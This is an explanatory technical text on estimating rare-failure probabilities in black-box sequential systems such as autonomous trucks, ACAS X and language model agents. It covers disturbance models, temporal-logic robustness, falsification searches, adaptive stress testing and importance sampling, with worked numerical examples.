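# Estimating the probability of rare failures in black-box sequential systems

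## Simulated testing of systems that act step by step

A sequential system repeatedly takes an action and then receives new information about its surroundings. Examples include driving programs, aircraft collision-avoidance systems, and language model agents that call software tools to finish a task. Safety validation checks whether such a system behaves acceptably in the conditions it will meet in use. One result is the failure probability, which is the chance that a single run ends in a failure such as a collision.

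Engineers estimate the probability of failure because they often cannot guarantee that a system will never fail. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that an oncoming car can always swerve across the line at the last moment, and no driving program can avoid every collision of that sort. Testers use a simulator because a mature system rarely fails on public roads, and a road test that does catch a failure may hurt somebody.

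In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested the driving software of a commercial autonomous truck in simulation. In their main scenario, another vehicle cuts into the truck's lane, and a run counts as a failure if the two collide. At every step, they added a random error to the other vehicle's position as perceived by the truck. They ran 2,000 simulations with randomly drawn errors, which took 26 hours and produced no collisions. Two methods that steer the errors toward danger did find collisions in the same scenario. For comparison, a simple textbook model of a driver crashed in 40% of its runs with randomly drawn errors.

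### One step of a simulation

The system under test is the controller, program or model being examined. Each simulated step begins with a state, $s_t$, which describes the simulated world at step $t$, such as each vehicle's position and speed. The simulator uses the state to produce an observation, $o_t$, which contains the sensor readings. The system under test receives the observation and outputs an action, $a_t$, such as braking. The environment then moves to a new state, $s_{t+1}$, and the loop repeats. The number of steps in a run is the horizon, $T$.

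A disturbance, $x_t$, is a random input that the tester can control, and it may enter at any point in the loop. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, write one step as

$$o_t \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, x_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid o_t, x_t), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t, x_t)$$

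The symbol $\sim$ means "drawn at random from", the vertical bar means "given", and $\pi$, the policy, is the system's rule for choosing actions. The disturbance appears in all three places because $x_t$ can hold separate numbers for the sensors, the system's own actions and the outside world. *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (2022) gives simple robot examples of each: a sensor that gives a wrong reading of the robot's state, a drone motor whose thrust differs from the command, and a wind that pushes on the drone's centre of mass. In the truck example, the whole disturbance enters through the observation.

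An error at one step affects later steps. If the truck perceives the other vehicle as farther ahead than it is, it brakes late, which changes the next state and therefore the next observation. A tester therefore cannot record sensor readings in advance and feed them in. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2024) makes this point in criticizing the usual way of setting up such tests. The camera image at step 30, for example, depends on where the car is by then, which depends on its earlier actions, so the simulator has to generate the readings during the run.

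A trajectory, $\tau$, is the full record of a run, including its states, observations, actions and disturbances. Trajectories get large quickly. One test problem in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) has noise on 6 observations at each of 200 steps, so a tester must choose 1,200 numbers for every run.

Language model agents fit the same loop, with text and tool call results in place of sensor readings. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) reviews 262 papers on validating such agents and concludes that testers have to judge whole trajectories, since failures often come from how planning, memory and tools interact, even when each part works correctly on its own. The review also notes that an agent can produce different trajectories from the same starting state, because its outputs are partly random and tools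 are not always available.

### How likely each disturbance is

A tester who can choose any disturbance can make almost any system fail. For example, the truck will drive into the vehicle in front if it receives a false reading that the vehicle is a kilometre away, but that failure is not very informative. Testers therefore use a disturbance model, $p$, which is a probability distribution that gives the likelihood of each disturbance in real operation. Engineers build it from data or expert judgement, and it can be wrong.

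Warner and colleagues model the error with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution centred on zero. Its standard deviation along the road is $0.02$ times the distance to the other vehicle, plus 1, so it is 2 at a distance of 50 and 3 at a distance of 100, in the same units as the distance.

Position error is continuous, so the chance of any exact value is zero. A probability density instead gives probability per unit of length. With a standard deviation of 2, the density at zero error is about 0.2, so the chance of an error within an interval of width 0.1 around zero is about $0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.02$. At an error of 4 the density is about 0.027, so errors near 4 are about one-seventh as likely as errors near zero. A density can exceed 1 because it is not a probability. For example, when the truck's sideways distance is zero, its sideways error has a standard deviation of only 0.2, so the density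 peaks at about 2.

The noise model is also an example of conditional probability, the probability of one thing given another. The spread of the error depends on the distance, which is part of the state, so we write the density of the disturbance given the current state as $p(x_t \mid s_t)$. For plain events, the probability of A given B is the probability that both happen divided by the probability of B. Suppose 200 of 1,000 simulated runs take place in rain, and 12 runs end in a collision, 10 of them in rain. The probability of a collision given rain is $10/200$, or 5%. The probability of rain given a collision is $10/12$, or about 83%. The two are easy to confuse, but the first measures how dangerous a condition is, while the second measures how common that condition is among failures.

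Multiplying the conditional densities along a run gives the density of the entire trajectory:

$$p(\tau) = p(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid s_t)\; p(o_t, a_t, s_{t+1} \mid s_t, x_t)$$

The symbol $\prod$ means "multiply over all steps", and $p(s_1)$ is the density of the starting state. The last factor is the product of the densities of the observation, the action and the next state, each as in the one-step formula above. Often the disturbances are the only source of randomness. The starting state and the list of disturbances then determine the trajectory, so a tester can reproduce it by replaying the same list from the same starting state.

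### Black boxes and white boxes

A black box is a system that a tester can run and observe but whose internals are unknown or too complex to reason about. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) also includes systems whose owners hide the internals on purpose, for instance to protect proprietary information. Its ship simulation joins component models from different makers, who can supply them as compiled code that nobody else can read. A white box is a system that can be described completely in mathematics or a formal modelling language.

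With a white box, formal verification can give a stronger result than testing. It proves that a safety property holds for every possible behaviour of the model or produces a counterexample, whereas testing covers only the behaviours somebody tried. But verification is usually more demanding. Model checking, one family of verification methods, works through all states and paths, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of steps. For example, ten possible disturbances at each of 50 steps make $10^{50}$ sequences. Automated theorem proving searches for a logical proof, but if the program fails to find one, the engineer still does not know whether the property holds. Lee and colleagues observe that applications of both methods tend to simplify the model or check only part of the system, and the proof then covers only the simplified model or the part checked.

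Learned components make it harder to prove that a system is safe. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) notes that verification tools can prove properties of small neural networks by analysing their weights, but that networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large for these techniques. A proof about the network alone would also be insufficient for a requirement such as "The vehicle shall not collide with pedestrians", which depends on the pedestrians as well as the vehicle, so the proof must also cover a model of the street.

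Treating a system as a black box is partly a choice. Engineers who trained a large network have access to its weights, but may still test it as a black box because they can learn little of use from the weights. In such testing, a run of successful tests makes frequent failures less plausible but never proves that the system has no failures.

### From a safety requirement to a score

A simulator must classify each trajectory as a failure or a non-failure. It can return only that label, but most methods work better with an evaluation function $f(\tau)$ that scores how close the trajectory came to failing. The trajectory is a failure if $f(\tau) \ge \gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the failure threshold.

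For collisions, the score is usually based on the miss distance, the smallest gap between the vehicles at any time in the run. The score is the negative of this distance, so smaller gaps score higher, and $\gamma$ is zero. A run that missed by one metre scores −1, and a run that missed by forty metres scores −40. Both runs are safe, but the scores let a search program favour variations of the first.

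Requirements with several conditions need more care, and here many testers use temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how quantities behave over time. Corso and colleagues give the example of two aircraft that must never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment, an event that aviation calls a near mid-air collision. With $d_h$ and $d_v$ for the two gaps, the requirement is

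$$\Box\, \neg (d_h < 500 \,\wedge\, d_v < 100)$$

where $\Box$ means "always", $\neg$ "not" and $\wedge$ "and". On its own the formula is either true or false of a trajectory. Fainekos and Pappas, in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, proposed to grade it instead. The grade, called robustness, is positive when the trajectory satisfies the formula with room to spare and negative when the trajectory violates it.

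The rules for computing robustness, as *Exact Smooth Reformulations for Trajectory Optimization Under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) sets them out, are short. "Not" flips the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "always" takes the smallest value over time. The condition $d_h < 500$ has robustness $500 - d_h$, and $d_v < 100$ has $100 - d_v$. The "and" takes the smaller of these. Flipping the sign turns that into the larger of $d_h - 500$ and $d_v - 100$, which makes sense, since the aircraft are safe as long as at least one of the two separations is big enough. "Always" then picks the worst moment:

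$$\rho = \min_t \, \max\big(d_h(t) - 500,\; d_v(t) - 100\big)$$

An invented encounter, in feet:

| Step | Horizontal gap | Vertical gap | $d_h - 500$ | $d_v - 100$ | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 300 | 1,500 | 200 | 1,500 |
| 2 | 900 | 60 | 400 | −40 | 400 |
| 3 | 520 | 80 | 20 | −20 | 20 |

The robustness is 20: the aircraft came within 20 feet of breaking the rule. If the horizontal gap at step 3 had been 450, the last row would read −50 and −20, and the robustness would be −20, a violation. Corso and colleagues treat low scores as dangerous, while Delecki and colleagues treat high ones that way, so robustness has to change sign before it can serve as $f$. The first encounter then has $f = -20$ and the altered one $f = 20$, with $\gamma = 0$. (An aircraft pair exactly on the limit satisfies the rule as written yet has $f = \gamma$. With continuous distances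 this has probability zero, and nobody needs to worry about it.)

Robustness doesn't account for differences in scale between quantities, so those with large numerical values can dominate the score. An aircraft 200 feet outside the horizontal limit gets the same score as one 200 feet outside the vertical limit, although the first has exceeded its limit by 40% and the second by 200%. Dividing each margin by its limit would help in this case, but more generally a tester needs the range of each quantity and may not know it.

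The failure probability depends on the score only through the failure indicator, which equals 1 if $f(\tau) \ge \gamma$ and 0 otherwise. Two scores that agree on which runs fail have the same indicator, and so give the same failure probability. The rest of the score's scale serves only to guide a search. The expected value of a quantity is its average over all possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability. For example, the expected value of a fair die roll is 3.5. When disturbances are drawn from the disturbance model, the expected value of the failure indicator is the failure probability $\mu$.

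### What a method needs from the simulator

A simulator can be fully open to the tester even when the system being tested is a black box. For example, a tester who can't inspect a driving program's code may still be able to read the positions of all the simulated cars. The available methods depend on how much of the simulator the tester can access.

The methods that require the least access to the system submit a complete disturbance sequence and get back a score. General-purpose optimisers work this way, and so do the common forms of importance sampling, which draw disturbances from a substitute distribution and correct for the substitution. A company can offer this access without revealing anything about how its system works. But the method has to handle all the disturbances of a run at once, and the space of possible sequences grows exponentially with the horizon.

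Other methods choose each disturbance based on the current state, so they need a simulator that can start a run, advance it by one step and output the state. The main example is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which choices bring a high reward. Corso and colleagues see an advantage in that such a method has to represent only a rule for choosing the next disturbance, rather than the whole sequence. Sometimes the simulator outputs only part of the state. In the ship simulation of Sitorus and colleagues, the same observation can correspond to different hidden states, so they use a neural network that retains information from earlier observations.

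Methods that grow a tree of possible runs need to return to an intermediate state and continue differently from there, and the direct way to do this is to save the state and restore it. *Simulation Based Formal Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes a simulator with five basic commands: inject a disturbance, run for a given time, store the current state in a file, load a stored state, and delete a stored state. The FMI Standard, a widely used interface for packaging simulation models, also has a function that restores a saved state, though a model's maker need not support it. Restoring can save a lot of time. Suppose a tester wants 20 different endings for a 100-step run, all branching off at step 90. Simulating every run from the start takes 2,000 steps, while simulating the first 90 steps once and then 20 endings of 10 steps each takes 290. *Simulator Semantics for System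 Level Formal Verification* (2015) mentions test campaigns that take months, where the purpose of restoring is to avoid this kind of repeated work.

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, which they received as a compiled program with hidden internal memory. They controlled the simulation through its random seeds, the numbers that start a simulator's random number generator. The same seed always produces the same disturbance, so they could return to any earlier state by resetting the simulator and replaying the seeds that had led there. At each step the simulator returned the likelihood of the disturbance, whether a failure had occurred, and the miss distance. This method works with almost any simulator, but replaying the seeds takes time. Neighbouring seeds also produce unrelated disturbances, so a tester cannot make a gust slightly stronger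 by changing its seed slightly.

### An example with five sensor readings

A much smaller system is useful for seeing how the estimation methods work, because all of its trajectories fit on a page. A controller reads a sensor five times, and each reading drops out with probability 0.01, independently of the others. The system fails if three readings in a row drop out. Every run lasts five steps, even if the system fails before the fifth.

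The disturbance $x_t$ is 1 if reading $t$ drops out and 0 if it arrives. Since $x_t$ takes only two values, the disturbance model consists of probabilities rather than densities, with $p(1) = 0.01$ and $p(0) = 0.99$. There are $2^5 = 32$ possible sequences. Because the readings are independent, the probability of each sequence is a product of five factors. For 01110 it is $0.01^3 \times 0.99^2$, or a little under one in a million.

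A natural evaluation function is the length of the longest run of consecutive dropouts, with $\gamma = 3$. The sequence 01110 scores 3 and is a failure, while 11011 scores only 2 and is safe, even though it has one more dropout. The state only needs to record the current number of consecutive dropouts, staying at three once it gets there. A tester who can only submit whole sequences would submit 01110 and receive a score of 3. A tester who can read the state would see after the second dropout that another at the next step means failure, and one who can also save the state could store it at that point and run the remaining steps from there as often as needed.

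## Searching for disturbances that cause a failure

Random disturbances seldom make a mature system fail, as in the 2,000 uneventful truck simulations, so testers use algorithms to search for disturbances that do. Below, $x_{1:T}$ is the full list of disturbances in a run. The starting state is fixed and the disturbances are the only source of randomness, so the list determines the trajectory $\tau$.

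### Two search tasks

Falsification is the task of finding any disturbance sequence that makes the system fail:

$$\text{find } x_{1:T} \quad \text{such that} \quad f(\tau) \ge \gamma$$

Most-likely-failure analysis is the task of finding the failing sequence with the highest probability (or density) under the disturbance model:

$$x^*_{1:T} = \arg\max_{x_{1:T}} \; p(x_{1:T}) \quad \text{such that} \quad f(\tau) \ge \gamma$$

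where $\arg\max$ means "the value that maximises". In the example with five sensor readings, 8 of the 32 sequences fail:

| Failing sequences | Dropouts | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|
| 11100, 01110, 00111 | 3 | $0.98 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| 11110, 11101, 10111, 01111 | 4 | $0.99 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| 11111 | 5 | $10^{-10}$ |

Any of the eight solves the falsification task, but only the three in the first row solve the second. Lee and colleagues note that falsification programs usually search for the most severe violation. If severity is scored by the longest run of dropouts, the most severe violation is 11111, which is 9,800 times less likely than 01110.

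An optimiser needs a single number to maximise. For falsification, the score $f$ will do. For the likeliest failure, Corso and colleagues give a cost function that also includes the probability. With its sign and threshold changed to match the score used here, it is

$$J(x_{1:T}) = \begin{cases} f(\tau) - \gamma & \text{if } f(\tau) < \gamma \\ p(x_{1:T}) & \text{if } f(\tau) \ge \gamma \end{cases}$$

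Safe runs get negative values and failures get positive ones, and the most likely failure gets the highest value. For example, the safe run 11011 gets −1, while the failures 11111 and 01110 get $10^{-10}$ and $0.98 \times 10^{-6}$.

Corso and colleagues also give a version that may be easier to optimise. In the notation here, it maximises $f(\tau) + \lambda\, p(x_{1:T})$, where the tester chooses the weight $\lambda$. A bad choice of $\lambda$ makes the search return the wrong sequence. For example, the sequence 00000 has probability 0.95, so with $\lambda = 10$ it scores 9.5, while 01110 scores 3. The optimiser would therefore return a run in which nothing went wrong.

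### Optimising over whole sequences

The simplest search methods test whole sequences of disturbances and use only the resulting scores, because a black box gives no gradient (the direction in which the score rises fastest). They can get stuck at a local optimum, a sequence that no small change improves even though much better ones exist.

Simulated annealing can escape local optima because it sometimes accepts a worse sequence. It makes a small random change to the current sequence and runs the simulator. If the system fails, the search stops. Otherwise the algorithm keeps a change that raises the score, and keeps one that lowers it from $f$ to $f'$ with probability $e^{\beta(f' - f)}$. For example, if the score is the negative of the miss distance in metres and $\beta = 0.5$, a change that increases the miss distance from 10 to 12 metres is kept with probability $e^{-1}$, or about 37%.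 Evolutionary algorithms instead keep a population of sequences, combine the best ones and mutate the results.

Bayesian optimisation suits simulators that take a long time per run. It fits a statistical model to the scores of the sequences tried so far and uses the model to choose the next one. The usual model, a Gaussian process, works poorly with many samples and with long runs, which have many dimensions.

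Running some of the tests in a faster, less detailed simulator also saves time. *SimFusion* (2026) uses a classifier to predict whether a fast and a detailed simulator of a driving system would agree on a test. The fast simulator alone ran the most tests but found the fewest failures. Using both found up to 37% more failures than the detailed simulator alone in a scenario where another car cuts in.

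None of these methods uses the order of events within a run. If a disturbance at step 90 moves the system away from failure, the optimiser receives only a lower score at the end.

### Growing a tree of states

Path planning comes from robotics, where a program looks for a route from one position to another. In safety validation, the route leads from the starting state to a failure, and the disturbances do the steering. The most common algorithm is the rapidly exploring random tree. It starts with a tree that contains only the initial state and repeats these steps:

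1. Pick a random point in the state space as a temporary goal.
2. Find the state in the tree that is nearest to the goal.
3. Look for a disturbance that moves the system from that state towards the goal, for instance by trying several at random.
4. Simulate one step with this disturbance and add the resulting state to the tree.

The random goals make the tree grow into regions it has not reached yet, and each new branch reuses the steps that led to its parent. To help decide when to stop, the tester can also measure how much of the state space the tree covers.

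Besides access to the states, the algorithm needs a sensible measure of distance between them, which is hard to define when a state combines positions, speeds and the gear a car is in. Two states can be close by ordinary distance even though no disturbance leads from one to the other. The algorithm then repeatedly picks states at the edge of what the system can reach and fails to extend them. Corso and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to add a penalty to a state's distance after each failed attempt. Long runs remain a problem because the tree may have to grow very large before any branch reaches a failure.

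### Learning which disturbances to choose

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, here a rule that maps the current state to the next disturbance, over many simulations to increase the total reward. It works even when there is randomness the tester doesn't control, but it may need a very large number of simulations, and Corso and colleagues describe the training as complex and sometimes brittle.

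A trained policy can be reused, but a single failing sequence usually can't be. Sitorus and colleagues trained a policy to steer several ships into the path of a vessel with collision-avoidance software. The policy worked in different traffic situations and could also be used against another version of the software. Their reward discourages abrupt course changes, because otherwise the ships it steers could cause collisions by moving in ways no real ship would.

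### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to search for the most likely failure. It treats the search as a Markov decision process, a model of sequential decisions in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The states are those of the simulator, and the actions are the disturbances. The learning algorithm acts as an adversary to the system under test, whose actions are part of the simulator's transitions between states.

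Lee and colleagues define the reward as

$$R(s, x) = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one} \\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

Using log-probabilities as rewards makes the search favour likely disturbances. Reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards, whereas the probability of a sequence is a product of the probabilities at each step. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so the sequence with the largest total log-probability is also the most probable.

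The top line is a constant bonus for reaching a failure, which *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) notes is generally zero. Because the bonus is constant, a severe failure earns no more than a marginal one, and once the search has found a failure, it only looks for a more likely one.

The middle line penalises a run that ends safely by its miss distance $d$. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015) presented the first version of the method, in which this penalty was minus infinity. That matches the formal task exactly, but it gives a near miss and an uneventful flight the same reward, so the search was little better than random sampling until it found a failure. Using the miss distance instead gives near misses a higher reward, which guides the search towards failures.

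The penalty has to be large enough, though. In the sensor example, let $d$ be the number of further consecutive dropouts needed for a failure, and let $R_E = 0$. With natural logarithms, each dropout costs 4.61 and each reading that arrives costs 0.01:

| Sequence | Sum of log-probabilities | $d$ | Total with penalty $d$ | Total with penalty $10d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00000 | −0.05 | 3 | −3.05 | −30.05 |
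| 01000 | −4.65 | 2 | −6.65 | −24.65 |
| 01100 | −9.24 | 1 | −10.24 | −19.24 |
| 01110 | −13.84 | failure | −13.84 | −13.84 |
| 11111 | −23.03 | failure | −23.03 | −23.03 |

With a penalty of $d$, the best sequence is 00000, so the search learns not to cause any dropouts. With a penalty of $10d$, each dropout that brings the system closer to failure raises the total, and the best sequence is 01110. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) describes a more general reward with a constant penalty for every run without a failure and an optional term that ranks those runs.

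### Near collisions between aircraft

Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. A failure was a near mid-air collision. The disturbances were the pilots' commands while they were not following an instruction, and these commands were drawn from a statistical model based on radar data. The simulated pilots obeyed a first instruction after five seconds and later ones after three.

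The simulator hid its state, so the search chose random seeds instead of disturbances. The algorithm was Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of the choices made so far and estimates the total reward that follows each choice. Wherever it has been before, it picks the seed $x$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,x) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(s)}{N(s,x)}}$$

Here $Q$ is the estimated reward, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the state, and $N(s,x)$ is the number of times the algorithm chose $x$ there. The second term is large for seeds the algorithm has rarely tried, and the constant $c$ sets its weight. When the algorithm leaves the known part of the tree, it finishes the run with random seeds and uses the result to update the estimates. The number of possible seeds is so large that, without a cap on how many it tries at each state, the algorithm would never return to a promising one. The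 cap grows with the number of visits. With the settings in these experiments, a state with 100 visits has about 25 seeds.

The search found a near collision from 18 of 100 starting situations with two aircraft, using 2,000 simulated runs for each. With three aircraft, it found one from 25 of 100. In a comparison on two-aircraft encounters with equal computing time, random sampling found no near collisions.

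Several two-aircraft failures happened because the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five-second delay, so one was already the lower of the two when its pilot began to climb. In some three-aircraft encounters, all the aircraft received conflicting messages from the others and got the same instruction, so following it gained them no vertical separation. The ACAS X developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

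A second version of the method runs two systems side by side and rewards failures that only one of them has. Lee and colleagues used it to compare ACAS X with TCAS, the older system it was meant to replace. They searched from 2,700 starting situations for near collisions that happened only with ACAS X, and found 28, from 10 of the situations. A search for near collisions that happened only with TCAS, also from 2,700 starting situations, found 39, from 22 of the situations.

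Other researchers have since kept the decision process but changed the learning algorithm. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) mentions solvers based on deep reinforcement learning, which uses a neural network to represent the policy or value estimates. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs* applied this approach to a version of ACAS X for small drones.

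### Tilting a generative model towards failure

A more recent approach to falsification starts from a model that generates plausible runs and shifts it towards failures. Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DIFFTILT)*, use a diffusion model, a neural network that produces data by starting from random noise and removing the noise in small steps. Theirs generates an input sequence together with a prediction of the trajectory that will result. If $z$ is such a pair and $p_\theta(z)$ its density under the model, the tilted density is

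$$p_\beta(z) = \frac{p_\theta(z)\, e^{\beta S(z)}}{Z(\beta)}$$

where $S$ is a score that should be higher for runs closer to failure, $\beta$ is the strength of the tilt, and $Z(\beta)$ rescales the result so that the total probability is 1. Among all distributions with at least the same average score, this one differs least from the original model, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

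For the five sensor readings, let the starting distribution be the disturbance model and $S$ be the longest run of dropouts. Tilting with $\beta = 5$ raises the share of failing sequences from 3 in a million to 61%. It also changes the mix of failures. The sequence 11111 makes up 27% of failures after tilting, but about 1 in 30,000 in operation.

Tilting raises the share of failures exactly when the average of $e^{\beta S}$ is higher among failures than among safe runs, which roughly means that failures tend to get higher scores. Only the simulator gives the true score, so Khandait and colleagues train a second neural network to predict it. Their algorithm scores an initial batch of 4 to 16 runs and trains the predictor on them. It then generates candidates, nudging each denoising step towards a higher predicted score, and picks one at random, favouring those with higher predicted scores.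 The simulator runs that candidate's inputs. If the run is safe, the algorithm trains the predictor on it too and repeats the cycle. If the simulator confirms a failure, that failure is genuine even if the diffusion model predicted the wrong trajectory.

The comparison was with FReaK, a falsification program that fits a linear approximation to the system and optimises over that. Each method had ten attempts at every task. The figures below are for the diffusion model trained on 4,000 examples, with an initial batch of 16:

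| Task | DIFFTILT: successes | DIFFTILT: mean simulations | FReaK: successes | FReaK: mean simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tractor-trailer, no obstacles, strict tolerances | 10 | 30.9 | 1 | 133 |
| Tractor-trailer, random obstacles | 10 | 44.9 | 1 | 110 |
| Tractor-trailer, wide parking space | 10 | 56.3 | 10 | 26.8 |
| Five cars, minimum gaps | 10 | 18.1 | 10 | 110.5 |
| Five cars, nested time conditions (CC4) | 3 | 25.3 | 10 | 176.7 |
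| Automatic transmission, speed limit | 0 | – | 10 | 4.8 |

DIFFTILT found a failure in all ten attempts in each of the six tractor-trailer scenarios. The requirement in these scenarios was that the vehicle never reaches its goal, so a failure is a successful manoeuvre. DIFFTILT did worse on the automatic transmission, where it never found a failure for three of the ten requirements, while FReaK found failures for all of them. Two of the three concern which gear is engaged. Many different inputs produce the same gears and therefore the same score, so the predictor has no direction to follow.

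These results make DIFFTILT look better than it is in some respects. In the tractor-trailer scenarios it followed a detailed measure of progress towards the goal, which FReaK cannot use, and Khandait and colleagues give this as one reason for the gap. The simulation counts leave out the 4,000 training examples. With only 500 examples, DIFFTILT failed in every attempt at two of the six scenarios. The low average on CC4 is misleading because DIFFTILT had to stop after 46 simulations, so any success had to be quick. The result for the minimum gaps is more convincing, since all ten attempts succeeded within that limit.

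### Why a found failure is not a probability

A search can return a failing sequence along with its probability, but that probability covers only one of the ways to fail, so using it as the overall risk gives an underestimate. For the five sensor readings, the most likely failing sequence has probability $0.98 \times 10^{-6}$, which is a factor of three below the total of $2.98 \times 10^{-6}$ over all eight failing sequences.

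The error grows quickly with the length of the run. Suppose the controller reads the sensor 1,000 times instead of five and still fails after three dropouts in a row. The most likely failing sequence has three dropouts and 997 successful readings, and its probability is about $4.5 \times 10^{-11}$. But the three dropouts can start at any of 998 places, and other readings can drop out as well, so the failure probability is about 0.001, or about 22 million times higher. The probability of the single sequence is only a lower bound on the failure probability, and here it is too low to be useful.

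For continuous disturbances, a single trajectory has probability zero, so finding one that fails doesn't even give a bound on the failure probability. Lee and colleagues report a density of $5.3 \times 10^{-18}$ for one of their near collisions. They use such densities to compare how likely different encounters are, but a density doesn't measure how many similar encounters also end in failure.

The share of search runs that end in failure is also a poor estimate of the system's failure probability, because it depends on how well the search program chooses disturbances. A program that submits 11111 every time has a failure rate of 100% on a system that fails three times in a million. In the ACAS X work, 18% of the two-aircraft searches found a near collision. Lee and colleagues also quote a near-collision probability of $1.7 \times 10^{-4}$, about a thousand times lower, from almost six million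 ordinary simulated encounters with a later prototype. The two prototypes differ, but most of the gap arises because each search had 2,000 attempts and learned from them.

A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. The other 82 two-aircraft searches found no near collision, and Lee and colleagues could not tell whether none was possible from the starting situation or the algorithm had missed one.

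### What engineers do with the failures

The usual defense of searching for failures is that it gives engineers something specific to fix. The designers of ACAS X can learn what to change from a recording of three aircraft obeying the same instruction, but not from an estimated failure probability of $1.7 \times 10^{-4}$. The recording is only useful if the failure can also happen outside the simulator. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) reports field tests of six faults found in simulated drones. Four of them also occurred in the field, and the other two came from differences between the simulator and the real drones.

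Deciding whether to fix a failure often requires knowing how probable it is. Some of the ACAS X failures began when a pilot flying level suddenly accelerated towards another aircraft. The designers could have made the system intervene earlier, but it would then have raised more alarms on ordinary flights. Whether the change is worth the extra alarms depends on how often pilots make that manoeuvre, which Lee and colleagues judged to be extremely rare.

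The failures a search finds can also help to estimate the probability of failure. Importance sampling needs a proposal that produces failures often, and Corso and colleagues note that any of the three families of search could, in principle, provide examples for building one. The importance weights then correct for the proposal making failures more common than they really are. The main risk is mode collapse, because a search for the most likely failure isn't designed to find more than one kind, and a proposal built from its results may almost never produce the others.

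## Failure probability as an expected value, and estimating it by counting

The failure probability covers all the ways a run can fail, including those a search never finds. Its definition uses the trajectory density $p(\tau)$, the product of the density of the starting state and the conditional densities at every step. The failure probability is the integral of this density over the trajectories that fail:

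$$\mu = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p}\big[\mathbb{1}\{f(\tau) \ge \gamma\}\big] = \int \mathbb{1}\{f(\tau) \ge \gamma\}\; p(\tau)\, d\tau$$

Here $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ is the failure indicator. It equals 1 with probability $\mu$ and 0 with probability $1-\mu$, so its expected value is $1 \times \mu + 0 \times (1-\mu) = \mu$. Writing the probability as an expected value is useful because a sample average can estimate an expected value. Calculating the integral directly is infeasible for most black boxes, since nobody knows where the failing trajectories lie and the integral can have more than a thousand dimensions.

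The same quantity appears in the failure distribution, which is the distribution of trajectories given that they fail:

$$p(\tau \mid f(\tau) \ge \gamma) = \frac{\mathbb{1}\{f(\tau) \ge \gamma\}\; p(\tau)}{\mu}$$

This is the usual rule for conditional probability. The numerator integrates to $\mu$, so dividing by $\mu$ makes the total 1, and $\mu$ is the normalising constant of the failure distribution. It cancels when a program compares the densities of two failures, so a failure with twice the density of another under $p$ is also twice as likely among failures.

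### The exact value for five sensor readings

With five readings, the integral is a sum over the eight failing sequences. Three of them have three dropouts, four have four, and one has five:

$$\mu = 3(0.01^3 \times 0.99^2) + 4(0.01^4 \times 0.99) + 0.01^5 = 2.98 \times 10^{-6}$$

A shorter route is to ask where the first three consecutive dropouts begin. They begin at reading 1 with probability $0.01^3$. To begin at reading 2 or reading 3, the reading just before has to arrive, so each of those cases has probability $0.99 \times 0.01^3$. Adding the three cases gives

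$$\mu = 0.01^3 \times (1 + 2 \times 0.99) = 0.01^3 \times (3 - 0.02)$$

which is the same number. For long runs the list of sequences becomes unmanageable, and a recursion over the steps has to replace it.

Dividing each failing sequence's probability by $\mu$ gives the failure distribution. The sequences 11100, 01110 and 00111 each make up 32.9% of failures, and the other five together make up the remaining 1.3%.

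A million independent runs produce 2.98 failures on average. The chance of at least one failure is $1-(1-\mu)^{1{,}000{,}000}$, or about 95%.

### What the average covers

The expectation averages over the starting state, the disturbances and any other randomness in the simulator, for runs of a fixed length. Changing any of these can change $\mu$. For example, if every run starts just before another vehicle cuts in front of a truck, $\mu$ is the probability of a collision given a cut-in. If $\mu$ is $10^{-5}$ and the truck meets one cut-in every ten miles, cut-ins contribute a collision risk of $10^{-6}$ per mile.

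The horizon matters because a longer run has more opportunities to fail. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (López, 2026) counts a run of a simulated wireless network as a failure if the network enters an undesirable state at any time up to the horizon. Under this kind of definition, extending the run can raise the failure probability but never lower it. This is why the sensor system is much more likely to fail over 1,000 readings than over five.

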